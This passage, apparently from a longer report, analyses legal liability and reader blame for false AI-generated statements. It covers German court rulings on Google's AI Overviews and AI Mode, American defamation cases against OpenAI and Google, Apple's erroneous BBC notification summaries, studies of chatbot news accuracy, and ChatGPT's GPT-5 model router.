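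In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had also relied on a link to accurate information, and the tribunal rejected the argument for a similar reason. That link led to the right answer, whereas a reader in the Munich case who opened the law firm's article would have found a warning about another company, and might have taken it as confirmation, assuming the company was using a different name. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) argues that readers will have trouble checking an invented statement because it has no source. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that people click on links less often when an AI summary appears.

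The last main reason, in paragraph 46, concerns people harmed by a false overview. Someone defamed on an ordinary website can sue the website, but the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company harmed by a false statement that took some research to disprove could have no effective legal remedy against anyone.

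### A broad or a narrow rule

It is unclear which of these reasons would be enough without the others. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a builder has gone bankrupt, and an overview accurately restates the report in new sentences. The wording and structure are still Google's, as in paragraph 34. But every claim in the overview comes from the article, and the builder can sue the newspaper, so the reasons in paragraphs 35 and 46 do not apply. The check proposed in paragraph 39 would not catch the error, because the overview and the article agree.

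A later passage suggests that the Munich court would hold Google responsible anyway. Some of the banned statements, such as the claim that the publishers did not unlock digital content customers had paid for, may have come from customer reviews. In paragraph 81 the court held that Google had made these claims its own by composing new statements from them. On that broad reading, rewriting a source can be enough to make Google answerable for the source's content. The invented connections are a firmer basis for the ruling, and a higher court could uphold most of the injunction without adopting the broad reading.

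The judgment also leaves open when Google's duty begins. The court called Google a direct interferer, which would normally mean that nobody has to warn it first. In paragraph 45, however, the court said that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. A company that must look into every specific complaint needs people or software that can work out whether a claim has support, and it could no longer dismiss a complaint because the violation is not obvious.

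### Google's other arguments and the claims that failed

Google also argued that the publishers had not shown the statements to be false. It submitted negative customer reviews and forum posts about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. The court answered that anonymous reviews did not prove that their contents were true, and that these described unhappy subscribers rather than people who had subscribed without knowing it. The publishers had also submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google raised no specific objection to it.

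When a factual claim seriously damages a reputation, German law requires the party responsible for it to prove that it is true. Google could not prove some of the claims, including that the publishers ignored written enquiries. Another claim, which appeared in one overview, was that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers lost on that point because they had not shown that the claim was false.

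The publishers also lost their challenge to the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way, because neither overview contained it. The court could not ban a conclusion that readers might have drawn themselves. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court fees, and Google paid the other 80%.

The court classed the sentence about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German constitutional law protects even when it is unreasonable. But this opinion rested mainly on the invented link to the other companies, which weakened its protection. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. It considered offering AI search mainly a business activity. The court did not say that AI output has no protection, and Google could still defend an overview whose opinion rested on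 true facts.

Google's last argument was that machine learning had revised the text, so there was no danger of repetition and no need for an urgent order. The court noted that, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if that happened. Signing one is the usual way to remove the risk of repetition under German law. The court also refused to limit the injunction to Germany.

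### Scent twins in Berlin

In the Berlin case, LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a perfume and cosmetics group that sells well-known brands objected to what Google displayed when people searched for *Duftzwillinge*, or "scent twins", perfumes that imitate a famous scent. Some queries asked for scent twins in general, and others asked for twins of a particular brand. Overviews explained the term, listed sellers of imitations and linked to their websites. Similar answers appeared in AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search where users can ask the AI questions and follow-up questions. Advertisements for the branded perfumes and for imitations appeared above some overviews.

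The company said Google was using its trademarks to promote copies. It argued that Google developed and trained the AI, decided which pages the AI could draw on, and placed the answers in the most prominent spot on the page. It also said Google earned money from advertisers who sold imitations. Google replied that it was summarising information from other websites, and that users could see this from the links.

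An owner of an EU trademark can stop another business only if that business "uses" the mark in the legal sense. The EU's Court of Justice requires active conduct and control over how the mark appears, and the business must be using the mark in its own commercial communication. In 2010 the court held that Google does not use a trademark when it lets advertisers choose it as a keyword, even though they pay for this. In a 2022 case about the shoe brand Louboutin, it held that an online marketplace may be using a mark if shoppers could believe the marketplace itself was selling the goods.

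The Berlin court found neither the control nor the commercial communication required. It held that an answer's content depended on which published information fitted the user's question, and that Google did not steer it. Nothing suggested that the AI favoured pages belonging to Google's advertisers. The judges also thought that a reasonably attentive user would see the answers as a new format for search results and would not think Google was involved in selling the perfumes. The advertisements made no difference, because earning money from advertisers does not make their message Google's.

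The company's claim under unfair-competition law also failed. Google does not sell perfume, so it was not the company's competitor. The answers might bring some business to the sellers of imitations, but Google received nothing for the links and had no contract with the sellers to include them. The court treated any extra sales as a side effect.

The perfume company had sent Google a complaint but said expressly that it was not accusing Google of ignoring it. It wanted a ban on the brand names in these answers whatever their source. The Berlin judgment therefore gives no guidance on what Google must do once someone tells it that an answer breaks the law.

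### How far the two rulings conflict

Both rulings could be right, because an overview could be Google's own statement under personality rights, which protect a person's or company's reputation, without being Google's own use of a trademark. A magazine that prints a list of cheap imitation perfumes, for example, is making its own statement but is not advertising perfume on its own behalf. The facts also differed. The perfume company did not base its case on invented information, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the texts largely stayed within what the ordinary search results showed. The firm concludes that the rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, and that a provider runs more risk the further an answer departs from its sources.

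But the courts did disagree about how people understand an overview. Each asked whether an ordinary user would think Google had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Munich court found that the overview was a self-contained answer that readers had no reason to question. The Berlin court held that readers know the AI is summarising other people's pages, and would know this even if it did not expressly refer to its sources. The Berlin court could have rejected the trademark claim without this finding, because nobody would mistake Google for a perfume seller.

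The two courts also meant different things by control. The Munich court considered the whole system, which Google built, offers and can change by altering its algorithms. The Berlin court considered the particular answer, whose content came from what others had published and which nobody at Google had chosen. Both descriptions are accurate. When the Hamm court ruled against Aesthetify, it followed the Munich approach and relied on the company's ability to have its chatbot changed. This seems the better test for a false statement about a person, because it identifies who can stop the statement from appearing again. If control required choosing the words of each answer, no operator of generative AI would have it.

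Lawyers who have commented on the cases are divided. The firm Grünecker doubts the Munich court's reasoning. Search engines have long ranked and presented information automatically, and the firm questions why combining that information in ordinary sentences should automatically make the result the provider's own. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could greatly expand liability and lead companies to block too much. It considers the Berlin court's view closer to European law's traditional distinction between supplying content and passing it on. It also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, under which providers are expected to document and manage risks but are not treated as the authors of every output.

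The objection is strong against the broad reading of the Munich decision, under which new wording could be enough, but weak against the finding on invented claims. Google's AI made a connection between the publishers and the other companies that no website had made before, whereas a search engine that ranks a page badly adds nothing to the page. The code of practice is also of limited help, because it covers how AI companies should manage risk and does not settle who must stop a defamatory statement.

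Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, supports the Munich court and sees German courts reaching the same conclusion under several laws. Besides Munich and Hamm, the examples are a Hamburg order against xAI over its chatbot Grok and a Frankfurt ruling from September 2025. The Frankfurt case is weaker support than the others. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges accepted in principle that a wrong overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Vetrugno does not mention Berlin.

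### Google's public reply, the appeal and a ruling on AI Mode

Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal against the Munich ruling. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported Google's position that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way overviews display web content. Google said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate, and that summaries sometimes miss context or misread a page, as all search features can. It also said that it acts swiftly against policy violations.

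High accuracy is a good reason to use overviews, but it does not help a business that an overview wrongly describes as a scam. The Munich record also casts doubt on Google's claim to act swiftly. A similar text was still appearing eight days after the complaint, and Google asked for more information two weeks after that.

Techdirt raises a more serious worry about other courts following Munich. No company can make AI answers completely accurate. Google could remove overviews from its German search pages and still have a search engine, but a chatbot can't work without generated answers, and some companies might withdraw from countries that adopt the rule. Google similarly told the Munich court at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The order is narrower than these predictions suggest. It bans particular statements about two companies, and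 the court left open whether a provider has to check anything before it receives a complaint. If the duty to check begins with a complaint, a company can meet it without making every answer accurate.

The appeal may not settle the matter for Germany. Interim injunction cases cannot go beyond a higher regional court, so the Munich and Berlin cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, though a full lawsuit over the same statements could. Aesthetify's case could also reach that court, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal, but it involves a company's advertising about its own doctors. The federal judges could decide it without considering what a search engine owes to third parties.

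In the meantime, a third regional court has sided with Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the Aachen court's order of 24 September 2026 on AI Mode. A doctor and former professor at a university hospital learned from a colleague that searching for the doctor's name and the German word for suspension from work produced a detailed but false answer. According to the answer, the doctor had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been in several employment disputes. All of this had happened to another former professor. The doctor asked Google to delete the text the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter on 15 September also had no effect.

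The Aachen court banned three versions of the text. It relied expressly on the Munich ruling and agreed that Google could have compared the answers with their sources. The judges wrote that Google would have found that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. They may have been right in this case, but asking the AI would be a poor general method, since a model that has confused two people may do so again when asked to check. The court also counted Google's knowledge of the complaints against it, so, like the Munich court, it did not have to decide whether Google is responsible for a false answer that nobody has reported. Pfitzer observes that the doctor had a court order less than four weeks after first hearing of the answer.

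### Warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*

The Munich court noted that nothing in the overviews warned of errors. In an American case a year earlier, warnings helped OpenAI win. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link Riehl gave it, but then produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the foundation's lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

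On 19 May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several separate grounds. Under Georgia law a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the court held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT interface warned of mistakes, ChatGPT had just told Riehl that it could not read the document, and Riehl had other material about the lawsuit to compare with the answer.

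Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. The court found no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had evidence that it had worked to reduce false answers and warn users about them. The court would not treat releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself, since this would mean liability without fault. It also considered Walters a public figure, so under American law he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and there was no evidence that it had.

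Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. The court also rejected the other kinds of damages, partly because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

The warnings thus helped OpenAI both by affecting how a reader would understand the answer and by providing evidence that the company had taken care. Only the first could have helped Google in Munich, because a claimant there does not have to prove carelessness to get an order against an interferer. Google was also in a weaker position on how readers would understand the answer. Riehl was a single user who knew the subject unusually well and had received a warning in the same conversation, while anyone who searched for the publisher could see the overviews, which began with a plain "Yes".

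*Walters* does not establish that a general notice protects a company whatever its AI writes. It was one trial court's decision, and OpenAI would have won on other grounds anyway. A standard line about possible mistakes, repeated under every answer, does not help readers tell which answers to doubt. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open Riehl's link was much more useful, because it concerned the document that ChatGPT then claimed to describe. An overview could similarly tell readers when no linked page supports a sentence. But a system able to detect that could also leave the sentence out, which is close to the check that the Munich court expected of Google.

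### *Wolf River v. Google* and Section 230

OpenAI did not base its defence in *Walters* on Section 230, the 1996 American law that protects online intermediaries. The law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". This protection is stronger than in Europe, because a service can generally keep it even after someone complains. But anyone responsible for creating or developing the information "in whole or in part" also counts as a content provider, so a service has no protection for material it helped to create.

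An American case with facts close to those in Munich could test whether an AI Overview falls under that exception. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in state court in March 2025. The company says an overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, and it is claiming more than $100 million. Google moved the case to federal court, and the two sides then argued about which court should hear it. By the end of 2025, no judge had decided whether the overview was defamatory or whether Section 230 protected it, and no federal appeals court had ruled on how the law applies to text from generative AI.

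The best precedent for Google is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision. A Google search for Colin O'Kroley's name returned a snippet, the short extract shown under a link, in which his name followed the words "indecency with a child". The name and the words came from different cases printed next to each other in a list of court decisions, and O'Kroley had faced no such charge. The court held that Section 230 protected Google. All the words came from someone else's page, and Google's software had only shortened and arranged them. A lawyer for Google could argue that an overview is a longer snippet and that the software makes the same kind of mistake when it mixes up two companies.

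The difference is that the words of an overview are new. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in another case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates content goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written and so would not be protected by Section 230, though his remark was not part of a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, but courts interpret a law's text and are not bound by what its drafters say decades later.

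An American judge would face much the same choice on this question as the German judges. If an overview repeats what a linked page says, the information arguably comes from "another" provider, and the injured company can sue the author of the page. If no linked page contains the claim, it is hard to name another provider. The attorney general had published accurate information about a lawsuit against other companies. A court could apply Section 230 to an invented accusation against Wolf River only by treating Google as passing on a statement that nobody else had made.

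## False news summaries: whom readers blame

In December 2024 some iPhone users in Britain received a notification that seemed to come from BBC News, with the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of the American health-insurance executive Brian Thompson. Apple's software had written the notification, and the BBC had never reported the claim. Air Canada and Aesthetify had chosen to put a chatbot on their own websites, but the BBC was not Apple's customer for the summaries and had no say in their wording.

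Readers may blame a publisher for a false summary and trust that publisher less afterward, even if no court would hold it liable.

### Apple's words under the BBC's name

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had reached the UK that same week. One feature condenses a group of notifications from an app into a line or so of text. Apple was both the operator and the model supplier. The BBC's position was much like that of the leaflet supplier in the pharmacy example, except that the screen showed the BBC's name.

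The notification combined three stories. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reported that the other two parts, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. A reader who already knew those stories therefore had some reason to believe the first. The BBC complained to Apple and said its audiences had to be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

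In an earlier case, on 21 November, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", although the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at another outlet posted a screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify.

Such a screenshot is hard to check because each phone generates its own summaries, so two people with the same news app may see different text, as The Independent's *Apple says it will update iPhone feature* explains. A publisher can look up the headline it sent out but has no copy of the summary a reader's phone generated from it. Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

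Readers saw the BBC's name on the false headline. Apple marked the grouped notifications with a small icon, but this helped only readers who knew what it meant. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy, told BBC News he was surprised that Apple had "put their name on" such a half-baked product.

### From an icon to a red warning

Apple did not respond to the BBC's complaint until January 2025, and by then its summaries had contained more errors. On 3 January, before the world darts championship was over, a summary of BBC alerts named Luke Littler as the winner, and another contained a false claim about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's sexuality, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). The BBC said that some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting.

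Apple's first remedy was better labelling. Tech.co's *Apple Promises to ‘Improve’ AI News Labelling After Complaints* quotes its promise of an update that would "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization". Tech.co pointed out that this would help only people who know that AI summaries can be wrong. A label might have spared the BBC some blame, but it would not have corrected the summary, so a reader who trusted Apple would still have believed that Mangione had shot himself.

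After another error, in a summary of Washington Post alerts, Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* calls this a rare U-turn. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. Generative AI could hardly meet that standard. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the BBC that, apart from human oversight, companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model never makes things up.

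Summaries for other kinds of app continued but now appeared in italics. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* lists the other changes: a label saying the feature was still in testing, a warning about mistakes, and a way to turn summaries off from the lock screen.

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's next major software release. Users could now choose which categories of app to have summarised. Apple put news summaries in italics with a note that Apple Intelligence had produced them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Anyone switching them on saw a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines.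 Verify information."

The italics and the note protect the BBC more than the warning does, because they appear with each summary and show that somebody else chose the words. The warning appears at set-up, perhaps months before the false headline arrives. It also relies on readers opening the original story, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing. Air Canada similarly expected Jake Moffatt to check its chatbot's answer against another page of its website.

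The relaunch seems to have drawn little controversy. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of any about a month after the finished version of iOS 26 came out. It also reports, from its writer's memory alone, about one wrong summary a week across all his apps in the old version and none in the new one. Apple appears to have improved the model when it changed the labels, so the lack of controversy could mean that there were fewer errors, or that readers noticed just as many but no longer attributed them to the BBC.

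### How often AI assistants misreport the news

Nobody outside Apple knows what share of its summaries were false. Better figures exist for chatbots that answer questions about the news. The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The BBC led the joint research.

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, including Germany's ARD and ZDF, Radio France, Ukraine's Suspilne and NPR in the United States. In late May and early June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were chosen from ones audiences had asked, and most broadcasters translated them into their own language. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

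Journalists from the broadcasters then reviewed 2,709 answers. They judged whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant that was not in the source, and whether it gave enough context. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or said they didn't know.

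They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, significant in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The assistants differed a good deal:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
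| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's results raise the averages considerably. For the other three assistants combined, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of some kind, and about 18% had a significant sourcing issue.

Sourcing errors are the most dangerous to a publisher's reputation because they can attach its name to something it never reported. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini based its reply on a Radio France comedy segment, presented the jokes as fact and added words to a quotation. It linked to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph as its source, but the video contained none of the information. The evaluator wrote that the chatbot was spreading false information "using the name of Radio France".

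The 31% figure for sourcing errors includes answers that cited no source at all. Those answers may be unhelpful, but they don't attribute anything to a broadcaster. The share of answers that credited a named broadcaster with a false claim must therefore be lower than 31%.

The broadcasters' test method probably affected the results too. Asking for a particular broadcaster's material gives an assistant more chances to misquote that broadcaster than an ordinary question would. The journalists were also judging how other companies had used their employers' work, and those employers want changes: the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) calls on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. An invented quotation is still an error, but the journalists' ties to their employers could influence whether they rated missing context as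 "some" or "significant".

The subject of the question also mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those on how many countries were hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants did worst on stories that were still changing, which news alerts are most likely to cover.

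In the BBC's own part of the research, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the work regularly, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results describe the free assistants of mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of newer models.

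### How many readers open the source

A reader who opens the original story can discover that the publisher never said what the summary claims, but few readers open it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages.

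They also clicked ordinary results less often, on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

The 1% figure is fairly reliable, though Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and so missed some clicks. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because Google does not add summaries at random. Summaries appeared for only 8% of searches of one or two words, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a single word may be looking for a particular website and will click on it, while someone who types a full question may want only a short answer. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some of those summaries may have looked different in March.

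Even so, Pew's data support the Munich court's view that readers of an AI Overview cannot be expected to check every link.

People describe their own habits more favorably. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Two accounts of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a large international survey, give very different figures, most likely because the percentages are of different groups. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the report as finding that 42% of chatbot users "always or often" click through to the original news source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts those who regularly do so at 4%, which is probably a share of everyone surveyed. About 10% of everyone surveyed used chatbots for news each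 week, and 42% of 10% is 4.2%.

Either way, 42% of users is far above the 1% of visits that Pew recorded, but the two figures measure different things. A person who opens a source once or twice a week may truthfully say "often" and still ignore most of the links they see. People who ask a chatbot about the news may also be more curious than people using Google for all kinds of searches. Pew's figure is still the better evidence for estimating how many false summaries a reader would catch, because Pew recorded what people did.

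### Blame for the publisher

The BBC published separate audience research alongside the assistant study. According to the EBU's report, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, and audiences held both the AI companies and the news brands responsible. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People with that level of trust are the least likely to suspect the summary when something in it looks wrong.

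The 42% measures lost trust in the publisher, which is different from blame. Suppose a reader knows that Apple wrote the Mangione headline and thinks the BBC did nothing wrong. The reader could still sensibly rely less on any alert with the BBC's name on it if they cannot tell which ones Apple has rewritten. A clear label on every summary would solve most of the problem for this reader, who would then know that the unlabelled alerts were the BBC's own.

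Other readers may really think the publisher is at fault. Some will not know that AI was involved. Others may think a news organisation should police what technology companies do with its work, although the BBC's experience with Apple suggests it can do little beyond complaining. This blame would put the publisher in Elish's moral crumple zone. Elish was writing about individual workers, but the BBC had no more control over the summary on the phone than the pharmacist had over the chat assistant.

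*Generative AI and Audiences*, by the polling company Ipsos, reports similar findings from an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK. It found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, and that people still held media brands directly responsible. These views are compatible, since one concerns who should make the rules and the other who should answer for a particular piece of news. However, the survey was about AI in the media generally, including AI that broadcasters use themselves. If the BBC publishes a summary written by its own AI, it is the operator and people are right to hold it responsible. We can't infer much from their opinion on that about a summary the BBC neither commissioned nor saw.

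Publishers' names also affect how far people believe an AI answer. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,000 people in the UK that Ipsos ran for the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body. Among people who completely trusted the source an answer cited, more than 90% trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who had no view of the source either way and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it.

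Reeves concludes that readers trust an AI product more when it cites a respected publisher. The trade body has an interest in that conclusion, because its members want AI companies to value their work, and the figures show only a correlation. People who are trusting in general will tend to trust both the newspaper and the chatbot. If a publisher's name does have this effect, readers are more likely to believe a false summary that cites a publisher with a good reputation, and that publisher has more to lose when they find out. Gemini's answer about Musk, for example, would have done less damage to Radio France if readers trusted the broadcaster less.

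### Imagined errors and real ones

These surveys may well understate how much readers blame the publisher for errors in unlabelled AI summaries. To ask whether such an error would lower your trust in the publisher, a pollster has to tell you that AI wrote the summary, and knowing that may change your answer. The people who saw the Mangione headline before Apple added its labels had only a small icon as a clue, and some of them presumably blamed the BBC without considering anyone else.

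Survey answers could also overstate how much trust the BBC loses. It is easy to tell a pollster that you would trust the BBC less, but a reader who has used its app for ten years may forget one bad alert by the evening. Darley and Latané staged a seizure and timed how long students took to help, rather than asking them whether they would. The nearest equivalent here would be to follow people who had received a false summary and record whether they muted the app, complained (and to whom), or carried on as before.

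A randomised experiment could separate the influences on blame that Apple changed all at once. Researchers could show everyone the same false headline and vary only what surrounds it: one group would see the BBC's name alone, a second would see Apple's name beside it, and a third would see a warning about errors. Participants would then divide the blame among the AI, the company that made it, the publisher and themselves. Because participants would be assigned to groups at random, any consistent difference between the groups would come from what surrounded the headline. The Ipsos correlation between trust in a source and trust in an answer cannot establish cause.

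The same method could test whether a human-like persona, meaning a name, a face or a chatty manner, changes whom readers blame. Readers might blame the assistant more and the company less, as if the assistant were an employee who had let the company down. Or they might blame the company more for presenting software as someone to rely on. A survey question about assistants in general could not show which effect a persona has.

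Disclaimers may matter less than where a company places the text. The BBC's report on the suspension observed that chatbots all carry notices telling people to double-check, but that companies are putting AI text in increasingly prominent places, such as the top of search results, which itself implies that the text is reliable. People also have to notice a label before it can affect whom they blame. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that on average 24% of respondents across nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week, and 20% had seen an AI news summary in bullet points. These figures don't show how many of the others had scrolled past a label without noticing it.

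Participants in an experiment would still be judging a headline that had done them no harm. Someone who had repeated the story about Mangione to colleagues and then had to take it back might divide the blame differently. Real users who complain, for example about ChatGPT's hidden switching between models, do have something at stake, but their complaints leave out the views of users who weren't annoyed.

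## ChatGPT's router: a different model answers than the one chosen

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which looked to ChatGPT users like a single new model but was actually several models and a router that picked one for each message. OpenAI built and ran the models and put its own name on the answers, so it had no vendor or website to blame for a bad one. Users complained that they could not tell which model had answered them, and some later discovered that it was not the one they had picked.

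### Several models called GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem at length before replying. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user had explicitly asked for. For example, typing "think hard about this" could send the question to the reasoning model. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model answered instead.

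OpenAI kept training the router after launch, using records of when people switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to one model in August and another in October. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not publish the router's design.

It mattered which model answered. OpenAI tested three of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without letting them search the web:

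| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 55% | 40% |
| Fast model | 46% | 47% |
| Mini reasoning model | 22% | 26% |

The mini model's percentages add up to only 48%, presumably because it declined to answer about half the questions. It got far fewer right than the other two models, but also fewer wrong. ChatGPT could normally search the web, so its users would have seen different error rates. Still, someone who hit a usage limit halfway through a conversation could start getting noticeably different answers under the same name.

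OpenAI had a reasonable motive for hiding all this. ChatGPT's menu of models had grown long and confusing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he hated it (Zeff, 2025, *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*). *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) said that with GPT-5, users would not need to choose the "right" model. The best argument for a router is in a comment VentureBeat quoted before the launch, that it would make sure "doctors aren't stuck on 4o-mini", a small and much weaker model. Without a router, people who never open the menu get the default model, however hard their question.

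A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a good model made a mistake or the router sent a hard question to the fast model. OpenAI presented the router as temporary and said it planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model "in the near future".

### The menu comes back

The launch of GPT-5 went badly, and many users wanted GPT-4o back, the model they had used before GPT-5 became the default. People using ChatGPT on launch day could not tell whether they were seeing a bad model or a broken router. The next day, Altman told users that the automatic switching had failed for part of launch day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

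Within a week, OpenAI had restored a menu. Users could set GPT-5 to "Auto", which kept the router, or choose "Fast" or "Thinking" themselves, and GPT-4o returned as an option. Altman expected that "most users will want Auto". The Decoder wrote that users now had to make up for the router's failures and that the new choices might be even more complicated than the old ones.

The same update let users hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written an answer. This was a smaller change, and easy to ignore for people who didn't care, but it did more for fault tracing because users could check whether a disappointing answer had come from the fast model.

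### Messages about distress

The next dispute concerned safety. In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day programme of changes, including routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies sounded different. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system, in a post on X reproduced by Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care. The routing worked message by message, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was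 active "when asked".

Users said they found a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not announced, in the data that passed between their devices and OpenAI's servers. The Decoder reported a second one, "gpt-5-a-t-mini". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user writing as lex-au, describes a hidden "auto-switcher" that redirected messages without consent, and concludes that it reacted to much more than acute distress.

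These records are good evidence that a different model answered. They are weaker evidence of what triggered the switch, because users inferred that by comparing messages that were rerouted with messages that weren't. But OpenAI's statements support lex-au on the trigger. Its September announcement described a safeguard for "acute distress", while Turley spoke of sensitive and emotional topics in general, which would include a message about a pet's death from someone who may not be in any danger.

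The word "undisclosed" in lex-au's title is only partly fair. OpenAI had published its plan almost four weeks earlier, but it had not told people when a reply in their own conversation came from a different model.

Asking ChatGPT was a poor way to find out which model had written a reply. Users would only think to ask if they already suspected a switch. The router also handled each message separately, so even if the safety model had written the previous reply, the default model might answer the question "which model are you?" and correctly give its own name.

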